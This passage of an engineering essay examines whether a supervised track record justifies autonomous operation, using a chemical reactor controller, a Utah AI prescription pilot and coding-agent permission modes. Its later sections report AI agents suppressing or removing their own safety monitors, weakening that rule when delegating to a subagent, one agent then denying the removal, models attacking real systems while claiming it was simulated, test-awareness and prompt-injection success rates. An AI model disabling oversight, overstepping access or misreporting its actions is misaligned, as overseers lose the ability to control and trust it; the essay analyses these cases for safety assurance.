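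Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 790,000 representative proposals, none of them hazardous. That is 15 years of operation at this reactor, so most of the testing would have to take place in a simulator. AMLAS-RL requires the simulator to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the operating environment, and the supplier has to use measurements from the plant to show that it does. If the simulator's model of the cooling jacket leaves out the gradual build-up of deposits, the agent won't learn to allow for them, and an independent team that verifies the agent on the same simulator won't find the mistake.

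AMLAS also assumes the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the rest of the safety case. At the reactor, the rest of the safety case therefore has to show that two hazardous proposals a year are few enough to be safe under "act after approval". That depends on the operator stopping nine in ten of them, which testing the network cannot confirm.

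## Does a record earned under supervision count for autonomous operation?

After a year with approval switched on, the reactor plant has its own evidence in addition to the supplier's tests. The controller has made 52,560 proposals, the operators have accepted nearly all of them, and the high-temperature SIF has never had to act. The site engineer now wants to select "act alone" and cites this record as the reason. Microsoft's test for switching its repair agent to Autonomous mode relies on the same kind of record.

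Even if every entry is accurate, the record is weak evidence of how the system will perform at the new setting. The operators blocked most of the dangerous proposals, and their corrections kept the reactor in familiar states. People at the plant also knew that someone was checking.

### What approval hides

With the earlier figures of two hazardous proposals a year and nine in ten stopped, the SIF faces 0.2 demands a year. If these arrive independently, the chance of a year without any is

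*e<sup>−0.2</sup> ≈ 0.82*

A plant with this controller therefore has an 82% chance of no demands in its first supervised year, but would face two a year under "act alone".

Suppose one controller makes two hazardous proposals a year and a better one makes one every five years. Under supervision, the better controller has a 98% chance of a clean year. That is only 1.2 times the worse controller's chance, so a clean year is nearly useless for telling them apart. If they acted alone, the chances would be 82% for the better controller and 14% for the worse one, a ratio of six. Requiring approval protects the plant but removes most of the information about whether approval is needed.

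When an operator rejects a proposal, nobody sees what it would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem in self-driving cars, where a monitor either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done from data logged before the intervention, and the result depends on the analyst's model of the traffic. The reactor's log likewise contains observed outcomes only for accepted proposals, so an analyst can only estimate the outcomes of rejected ones.

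### Where the controller goes by itself

Rejecting a proposal also changes the controller's next inputs. Suppose the reaction can use up at most 70 kg of reagent an hour, and the controller tends to propose raising the feed by 1 kg an hour at each step because small increases have usually yielded a little more product. The operators accept these proposals until the feed reaches 70 kg an hour and then reject every further increase, so the record contains no hour with a feed above 70 kg.

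Under "act alone", the feed keeps rising and unreacted reagent builds up. If the vessel starts with no unreacted reagent, the amount passes its 100 kg limit after about 34 steps, a little under six hours. An expert reviewing each proposal separately would probably not call a rise from 71 to 72 hazardous, so a count of two hazardous proposals a year could include none of the proposals in this sequence.

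Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy a person's actions, describes a worst case for this kind of drift. Suppose the controller has a probability *ε* of making an error at each step in familiar states. If an operator corrects each error at once, the expected number of errors over *T* steps is *εT*. Without corrections, an early error can push the process into unfamiliar states, where every later step may be wrong. An error at the first step can then spoil all *T* steps, an error at the second can spoil *T* − 1, and so on, so the expected number of errors can reach about *εT*²/2. For a shift of 72 proposals and an error rate of one in 1,000, the expected number rises from 0.07 with corrections to as much as 2.6 without them.

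Real plants are usually more forgiving than that, because the BPCS corrects small disturbances and many processes settle on their own. But a supervised record can't establish how forgiving this reactor is, because the operators never let it drift far.

Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. The mix of inputs changes, but the right response to any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. At the reactor, the controller's own actions cause the shift, and nothing outside has changed.

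### When people know that nobody checks

A current pilot in Utah illustrates how removing a reviewer could change other people's behaviour. Doctronic's AI system handles patients' requests to renew prescriptions, and the plan is to phase out routine review by a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the pilot, mentions that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to adversarial use. The office considers harm to typical users unlikely, and hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

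When a doctor authorises every request, a patient who invents a medical history has to deceive both the doctor and the software. Without the doctor, the patient only has to deceive the software, and people who learn this have more reason to try. A record made up mostly of honest requests is poor evidence of how the system handles dishonest ones.

At the reactor, the change would probably be more innocent. An instrument technician may usually phone the control room before calibrating a temperature sensor, so that the operator knows to reject odd proposals for the next hour. Nobody wrote this down as a safeguard. Under "act alone", the technician may stop calling, or may reach an operator who no longer has proposals to reject. But a process engineer who knows that nobody will check the proposals may set the bounds more carefully. There is little direct evidence of how large these effects are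 in process plants. The best the plant can do is look for informal checks that depended on the approver and replace them before the switch.

### The rule of three

Suppose the plant did run the controller alone and saw no demands for *T* years. If the true rate is *λ* demands a year, the chance of such a clean record is *e<sup>−λT</sup>*. The plant wants to rule out any rate at which a clean record would have been a lucky accident, with a chance below 5%. Setting the two equal gives

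*e<sup>−λT</sup> = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/T*

By the rule of three, after *T* years without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*T* per year. The same rule works for separate operations. If each operation fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *e<sup>−pn</sup>* when *p* is small. That chance is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*, so after *n* successes one can claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*.

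| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 operation in 100 fails | 300 operations |
| Fewer than 2 demands a year | 1.5 years |
| Fewer than 0.2 demands a year | 15 years |
| PFH below 10<sup>−5</sup> an hour, the weakest bound for SIL 1 | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| PFH below 10<sup>−6</sup> an hour, the weakest bound for SIL 2 | 3 million hours, or 342 years |

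The existing SIF can handle up to 0.2 demands a year, so the site engineer would need 15 years of autonomous operation without a demand to show that the controller meets this target. A controller that exactly met the target would have only a 5% chance of completing the trial without a demand, and one that was ten times better would have about a 74% chance. A single demand would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and extend the trial to nearly 24 years.

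*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would need 275 million fatality-free miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than the average American driver. American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives a similar figure, about 300 million miles.

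The plant's one clean year under approval shows that there are fewer than 3 demands a year *with approval on*. The better the operators are at stopping hazardous proposals, the less this record supports removing approval. If they stop half, it is compatible with up to 6 demands a year under "act alone". If they stop nine in ten, the limit is 30.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, which the reactor's are not. Two proposals made ten minutes apart concern a vessel in almost the same state, so a week without incident may amount to only a few independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how much confidence an assessor can justify when they doubt independence. It finds that a longer clean record can eventually lower that confidence, presumably because a very long run of successes also suggests that the tests were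 too much alike. This problem does not arise if the software may be completely free of faults, as a simple nuclear protection system might be, but few engineers would assume that of a neural network.

### Promotion by counting successes

Some proposals require a clean record before an AI system gets more autonomy. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories in which AI plans and runs the experiments, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the AI carries out experiments while a person watches continuously. At Level 3, it works alone within defined limits, with a person on standby. The framework allows a move from Level 2 to Level 3 only after enough incident-free operation to validate the safety claims statistically, "typically hundreds of successful operations".

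Three hundred operations without a failure are evidence that the failure rate is below 1% per operation. At a rate just under 1%, a laboratory that runs 20 operations a day could still have a failure about every five days. At the reactor, 300 proposals take just over two days, and a controller that makes two hazardous proposals a year has a 99% chance of making none in that time. Whether hundreds of successes are enough therefore depends on how many operations will follow and how bad a failure would be, neither of which is reflected in a fixed number.

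*Safe-SDL* relies on more than the count. It places conventional limits between the AI and the equipment, and it simulates each operation before carrying it out. After a safety incident or a violated limit, the system also drops automatically to a lower level and stays there until people have found the cause and verified a correction. This demotion rule is easier to defend than promotion by count, because one failure can be good evidence that a system is not ready, whereas 300 successes are weak evidence that it is.

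In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the AI can process that category independently, according to Fortune (2026). *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the threshold as the first 250 patients. On either account, 250 reviews without an error would support an error rate below 1.2%, which still allows up to about 120 errors in 10,000 renewals.

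Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases to a physician, according to TechTarget. Without review, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would have led to a renewal that a physician disagreed with.

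Disagreements can be harmless. Doctronic's own physicians rated the cases analysed by the time of the state's status page as posing between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But the sample is small and the reviewers worked for the company, so the state has sensibly started an independent review. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every refill and that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

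### Reviewing what the approver rejected

The reactor plant's most useful evidence may be in its list of rejected proposals. If the operators stop nine in ten hazardous proposals, an average of 1.8 a year are added to the list, and there is an 83% chance that it contains at least one after the first year. An expert who examined the whole list would probably discover within a year that the controller is not ready to act alone, while the SIF's clean record would suggest that it is.

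Finding the hazardous proposal takes work, because operators who wrongly rejected one good proposal in ten would add more than 5,000 harmless entries a year. The expert could run each rejected proposal through a heat-balance model and study only those in which the vessel came close to its limit. This is easier than reconstructing traffic, because the model doesn't have to predict how other drivers would react. The method fails when the operator knew something the sensors did not record, such as the sound of a failing pump, so operators also have to enter their reasons.

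Salako and Muhammad's main warning is about logs that lack this detail. They study an alarm whose log contains the number of failures but not whether each was a false alarm or a missed danger. They show that claims based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic, even when assessors make cautious assumptions to compensate for the missing information. For the reactor, an entry containing only the word "rejected" could mean that the proposal was hazardous or that the operator merely disliked it. The log should also include the sensor readings, the autonomy setting and the model version.

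The expert should also examine a sample of accepted proposals, since the operators will have missed some dangers. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) similarly requires monthly figures on how often physicians agreed with the system, separately for the requests it accepted and those it denied.

If a thorough review finds no hazardous proposals in a year, the plant can claim fewer than 3 a year. That is a tenth of the limit of 30 from the SIF's record alone, but still 15 times too high for the existing SIF. The review also covers only proposals made in states that the operators allowed.

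### Silent running and reweighted records

In silent or shadow running, the controller calculates setpoints that nobody sees while the operators run the reactor as they would without it, and plant staff later compare the controller's setpoints with the operators'. Operators tend to follow recommendations they can see, so hiding the setpoints keeps the controller from influencing the decisions it is compared against. Shadow running costs little and carries no risk, so it suits the first months after installation and the first weeks after any change to the model.

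Its weakness is that the controller starts each step from a state that the operators produced, not one that resulted from its own earlier decisions. The creeping feed rate from the earlier example would appear in the log as a long series of proposals to go from 70 to 71, and the analyst would never see the controller operate at 100.

Off-policy evaluation tries to calculate what silent running cannot observe. It uses data collected under one way of choosing actions to estimate the results of another, by giving more weight to events that the new way would make more common. In the simplest case, each demand in the supervised record counts as

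*1 / (probability that the operators let such a proposal through)*

If operators let one in ten hazardous proposals through, each demand recorded under supervision counts as ten under "act alone". For a plant with two demands in ten supervised years, the estimate would be 20 demands in ten years under "act alone", or two a year, which is correct in the example.

The method works only if the operators let through at least some proposals of every relevant kind. If they rejected every high feed rate into a cold vessel, the record contains no outcomes for that combination, and weighting cannot supply them. The method also requires a good estimate of the probability of approval, which is in doubt for most approvers. If there were no demands, the method's estimate is zero whatever the weights are.

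Long sequences are even harder to evaluate. Suppose the operators accept 90% of proposals. The probability that they accept all 72 in a shift, so that the controller in effect runs the reactor alone, is 0.9<sup>72</sup>, or about 1 in 2,000. With two shifts a day, that happens about once in 2.7 years, and the estimate for autonomous shifts would depend almost entirely on that one shift. Off-policy evaluation is therefore more useful for single decisions, such as whether to renew a prescription, than for controlling a process hour after hour.

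### Simulation

A simulator lets the controller act alone and deal with the results of its own actions, so it is the only one of these methods that covers drift without risk to the plant. At 1,000 times real speed, it can simulate 15 years of operation in five and a half days. A clean result supports the claim of fewer than 0.2 demands a year, but only for the simulated reactor.

*Safe-SDL* also uses simulation to check each action. In its main example, the AI planner proposes injecting a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike of 300 °C, more than the reactor's cooling can handle, so the system rejects the command and the planner revises its plan to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. After each real operation, the system compares the prediction with the measurements and can restrict what the AI may do if the two keep diverging.

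That comparison would also help the reactor plant, because a year of operating under approval produces plenty of data for testing a simulator, even if it proves little about the controller. But the data cover only the states that the operators allowed, so the simulator is least tested for the conditions that autonomy would add, such as a large amount of unreacted reagent. The plant may need separate laboratory measurements for those conditions.

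### Staged release within narrow limits

Evidence that a system can safely act alone must eventually come from letting it act alone. Bishop and colleagues offer a way to do this gradually. They calculate how likely the system is to get through the next period without a mishap, rather than trying to prove a very low failure rate over its whole life. The assessor starts with some confidence, based on the system's design and testing, that it has no dangerous fault, then assumes the worst about how often it would fail if it does have one.

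With 82% initial confidence, a clean record supports 95% confidence that an equally long future period will also be clean. With 92% initial confidence, the same 95% applies to a period five times as long as the record, and with 50%, to one only a fifth as long. As Bishop and colleagues put it, the method "does not create evidence out of thin air", and most of the confidence in a long clean period has to exist before the trial begins.

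Nobody could justify the 82% figure for a network that may use the reactor's full range, but it is more plausible within narrow limits. If the controller may only move the feed between 58 and 62 kg an hour and the jacket temperature by two degrees, engineers can check by calculation that no combination overfills the vessel with reagent. Three clean months on the "act alone" setting within those limits would then support expecting another three. But wider limits let the reactor reach new states, so the plant needs a new calculation each time it widens them and can't just carry the confidence over.

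A supplier's clean record covers less time ahead if the supplier keeps releasing autonomy to more customers. If a clean record covers five times as much further operation, then with a fixed number of plants, one clean year covers the next five. If new plants join at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so one clean year covers only the next √(5 + 1) − 1, or about 1.45, years.

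In 2016, an AI system from Google's sister company DeepMind began recommending cooling settings for operators at Google's data centres to apply. By 2018, the system controlled the cooling directly, updating the settings every five minutes. The local control system checked each setting against safety limits, operators could take over at any time, and the developers restricted the AI to a narrower range than it could have used. Savings in cooling energy rose from about 12% at the start of autonomous control to about 30% within months.

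The project is a good model for the order of the steps, but its headline results are about energy, and Yokogawa's results from the Fadhili gas plant are mostly about efficiency. A safety case would benefit more from data on how often the limits blocked a setting and how often a safety function had to act, before and after the change.

### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A plant that can't test every state in advance can at least try to detect when the controller enters a new one. Hodge and colleagues distinguish several ways an input can be unfamiliar, using the example of a network that reads traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was built for. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may include too few images of it. The network may also have failed to learn a well-represented sign because the developers tuned training for the best overall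 score.

A detector that compares inputs with the training data has a fair chance of catching the first two signs. It will probably miss the last one, because nothing about the input is unusual.

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, built such a detector for a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles. It measures how far the incoming camera data are from the training data and estimates the probability that a difference that large would arise by chance. If that probability is below 1%, the vehicle stops using its reading of the sign and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

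For the reactor, the supervised record is the better comparison. A detector could return the controller to "act after approval" whenever the process left the states that the record covers. In the example of the creeping feed, it would respond soon after the feed passed 70, hours before the vessel became dangerous. But with a 1% threshold and 144 proposals a day, it would also raise one or two false alarms a day, and an operator who gets that many will soon take them less seriously. With a stricter threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but respond later to real drift.

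### When the model changes

Retraining the network can invalidate the record even if nobody changes the autonomy setting. The past year's proposals came from the old version, and the new one may well be better on average but worse with a cold vessel. If the supplier issues a new version every three months, no version collects more than three clean months, which by the rule of three supports only a claim of fewer than 12 demands a year.

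Discarding the old record would be wasteful, and methods exist for giving it partial credit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has operated in winter and now has to operate in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. With that confidence, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario adds less, because winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is worse.

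That ratio of about eight to one applies when the change is probably harmless, but the plant has good reason to expect demands to rise when it switches off approval. Except for hazards where waiting for a person is the main danger, it can't honestly claim that "act alone" is no worse, so this method gives the supervised record little or no credit.

For a model update, the claim is at least arguable, though Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. An earlier study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), treats a new version much like a new city. Even after 69 million fatality-free miles with the old version, and with 80% confidence that the new one is safer, the new version can still need extensive testing of its own.

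The reactor plant should therefore switch the system out of "act alone" whenever it is updated. It can run the new version silently beside the old one, replay the past year's most difficult hours through both, and examine every case where they differ before it lets the new version act. This works only if the plant controls when updates arrive. A customer whose agent runs in the supplier's cloud may learn of a new version only after the agent has started using it.

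## Can a permission setting confine a general-purpose AI agent?

The reactor controller has only two outputs, a feed rate and a jacket temperature. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model with tools for running commands, editing files, browsing the web or operating a computer's screen, so the same product can tidy a spreadsheet or delete a database. These agents also have autonomy settings, and one maker, Anthropic, has published detailed figures on how customers use them. The settings resemble operating modes. Each operating mode is assumed to have a specified behaviour and to be inactive when not selected, but agents fit both assumptions badly.

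### Four ways to give permission

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer four main arrangements.

| Setting | What decides whether an action goes ahead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for each action | The user, who accepts or rejects each request | Manual approval in Claude Code |
| Pre-approved classes | A rule that the user wrote earlier, such as "allow code formatters" | Allow rules in Claude Code |
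| Automatic approval | An automated reviewer, such as a second AI model | Auto mode in Claude Code, Auto-review in Codex |
| No approval | Nothing | Bypass mode in Claude Code, Full Access in Codex |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes automatic approval as a series of filters. Ordinary code first approves actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and actions that match the user's own narrow rules. It also approves edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that can block the action. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty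 in a session, a person has to decide again, which is a demotion rule much like the one in *Safe-SDL*.

A Claude Code user can change the permission setting with a key combination, and the supplier can change the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode. Users who had never chosen a default got a notice and moved from approving actions themselves to automatic approval. A customer's safety case that assumed a person approves each command would have become invalid, even though nobody at the customer had changed the setting.

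### What people do with approval requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

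The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic makes the product that did better, so people guarding their own systems may well be more careful than they were. Still, the testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous actions, far below the 90% assumed for the reactor's operator. At that rate, switching approval off would let through only about 16% more dangerous actions.

The same experiment shows that a person would add little to the classifier. The testers rejected 6 (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have rejected about 16 if people and the classifier failed independently. Commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a safety case can't treat the two as independent protection layers and multiply their miss rates.

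Users also change what a setting does. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python's, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. The menu may therefore show manual approval even though the agent needs approval for hardly anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches back to manual approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

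As users gain experience, they use full automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupt in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. This may be partly because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Among agents that customers build on Anthropic's models, people are involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Checking every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people oversee complex tasks less, even though errors in them may be harder to spot.

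### How good the second model is

The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, and real cases are subtler. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real agent actions that went further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. If a user asked an agent to clean up a proposed code change, for example, the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

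Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which tested it with synthetic attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the testers' commands.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people may choose different settings for different work. But both results suggest that the setting with less human approval may be safer for an inattentive user, contrary to the usual ranking of autonomy settings. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command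 carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The effect of a setting also depends on the underlying model. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. In these attacks, a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded under Full Access and 5.83% under Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. With the latest Claude models, 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode and none in auto mode, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode itself adds. A supplier that replaces the model can therefore change how much protection each setting gives, even if the menu of settings stays the same.

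### Limits outside the model

Approval determines whether an action goes ahead, while a sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer, limits what any action can reach. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy, which approval controls, from agency, which a sandbox restricts. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. Most of the permission settings above control autonomy, but restricting agency gives the strongest protection.

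Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside its workspace, and blocks the network by default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this cut approval requests by 84%. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine because Anthropic didn't want to rely on users who can't judge a command. The virtual machine is a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has selected, and passwords and keys stay outside it. The user can make a folder read-only, readable and writable, or writable without permission to delete.

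Those folder settings resemble positions on a mode selector, because they apply regardless of what the model computes. An assessor can test a read-only folder by trying to write to it, without understanding the network. An instruction such as "do not delete anything" only makes deletion less likely. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks and had to train the models specifically to do better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. An agent on an "act alone" setting is likely to work for long stretches, so limits that exist only as instructions are least dependable on that setting, where the customer most needs them.

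In a drill at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking task that included sending login credentials to an outsider. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks whether the user wanted an action had nothing unusual to detect, because the request came from the user. Limits outside the agent, such as blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of its reach, would have prevented the leak.

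Outside limits have their own faults. Claude Code used to load a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a malicious project could run code before the user answered. The protection took effect too late, a mistake ISO 16090-1 avoids by reducing a machine's speed before its guards can open. Cowork's network rules also had to permit traffic to Anthropic's service, and outside researchers showed that an attacker could use that service to get files out. Anthropic now treats each permitted address as permission to use everything available there. These are ordinary engineering errors, though, and engineers could find and fix them with the usual methods.

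### No complete list of actions

A standard can specify what a milling machine does in setting mode because the machine has a known set of movements, but an agent that writes its own programs has no known set of actions. Anthropic's auto mode relies on a list of commands that can run arbitrary code when it sets aside the user's broad rules, and Anthropic admits that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

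In one incident inside the company, an agent tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, an agent asked to arrange read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped both actions. Each was a plausible way to finish the job, and a hazard analysis done beforehand would probably have missed both.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this a general objection to conventional safety cases, which depend on well-specified boundaries and known failure modes. Developers discover what a large model can do only after training it, so the paper proposes safety cases that they keep updating as they discover new abilities. For some hazards, a customer with a sandbox can make a simpler claim about the agent's reach, such as "No action can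 change a file outside this folder", which covers even actions that nobody has thought of.

### Abilities that stay in the weights

Aircraft software has long included functions that some customers don't use. A manufacturer may install the same program in every aircraft of a type and enable an automatic landing function only for airlines that ordered it. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, calls the unused part "deactivated code". The developer must show by analysis and testing that nothing can activate it by accident, and must test it in the configurations that do use it. If software options select the configuration, the system must prevent anyone from accidentally selecting an unapproved one. Code that serves no requirement and was included by mistake is called "dead code", and the developer normally has to remove it.

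All this works because someone can identify the code for automatic landing. A language model's abilities, by contrast, are spread across its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. The agent uses the same weights whether it explains a deletion command or runs one, and selecting "advise" doesn't switch off any part of the network. Further training can make the model less likely to write such commands, but that falls well short of what DO-178C requires.

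The developer can deactivate the model's connection to the outside world, as a key switch does for the reactor controller. An assessor can verify that the agent has no tool for running commands and no credentials for the database.

### When "no internet access" was only a statement

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, as if a selector showed one mode while the machine was in another.

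The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, although it usually carried on when researchers reran the test from earlier points. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating in its written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, it still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes this to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task.

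Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything, and believes that isolating the tests from the internet as planned would have prevented the incidents. The second point matters more for a safety case because someone could have checked the isolation before each test by trying to connect, but no comparable check could show that the model would respect the stated limit.

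Anthropic also ran its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of them. A separate monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This is a reason to hide the agent's explanations from whatever approves its actions.

A model that draws conclusions about its own situation is also harder to test. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show what they would do to a real system. OpenAI similarly warns that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being evaluated limits what its test results show.

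The same difficulty could affect autonomy settings. An agent might infer from its instructions, or from the absence of rejections, that nobody is checking, and then behave differently than it did when its actions needed approval. These incidents don't establish that agents do this, but a tester can't rule it out. Hiding the setting from the model may help. In the first version of Cowork, the model ran inside the virtual machine, unaware that it was in one. Anthropic later moved the agent outside and kept only its code execution inside, because any failure of the virtual machine had made the product unusable.

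### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases from its own engineering work in which AI agents weakened their own monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in both cases the agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it.

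Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes two cases more fully. In one, a researcher had told an agent not to post messages while it searched a workplace chat. The agent at first concluded that the instruction didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, then reversed itself and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording, but its findings no longer reached anyone. In the other, a user asked an agent to copy part of a reference program that had no monitor. Another agent had told it never to disable monitoring. When it delegated the work to a subagent, it softened this requirement to "as appropriate", and both agents took that wording as permission to remove the monitor. The main agent later denied having removed it.

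OpenAI says the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence but admits that it has no satisfying explanation. The model in the second case, GPT-6 Astra, had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra can behave better on average and still remove a monitor when a task seems to call for it.

Zorz also reports that OpenAI had seen several agents launch new programs with monitoring switched off, although the agents themselves were still monitored. This may be the bigger problem for anyone designing an autonomy setting, because a setting that applies only to the first agent doesn't confine the work it passes on. OpenAI has instructed its Auto-Review system to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of work and to automatically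 shut down anything that falls short. An automatic shutdown could work much like a mode selector, provided that no agent can edit the program that enforces it.

### When the worst outcome is bounded

None of this proves that customers should keep agents on manual approval. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, and argues that engineers should cap the damage. If a sandbox contains only a copy of some non-confidential code, and the agent can't reach anything outside it, the worst result is probably a wasted day. The customer can accept that risk without knowing anything about the model's reasoning, just as a plant can use a neural network that nobody can certify if a conventional limiter constrains its output.

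Anthropic also opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, because they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather regulators ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the experiment with the testers supports it.

The argument holds only as far as the bound does. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day takes about eight irreversible ones. The estimate also relies on a model to classify each action in context. Logs can help people undo a bad edit, but not take back leaked data. Isolation can also make agents harder to monitor. Cowork's virtual machine kept out the security software that companies run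 on their own computers, so administrators have to retrieve event logs afterwards.

Suppose the reactor plant uses an agent to review the controller's rejected proposals and write a weekly report. The agent works on a copy of the records and has no connection to the BPCS. Running it without approval is reasonable, because the worst outcome is a misleading report, which an engineer can check before acting on it. A few months later, someone lets the agent edit the controller's configuration file to correct a typing error. That file also contains the bounds on the feed rate. The agent's autonomy setting has not changed, but a mistake could now contribute to a runaway.

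### Certificates for autonomy

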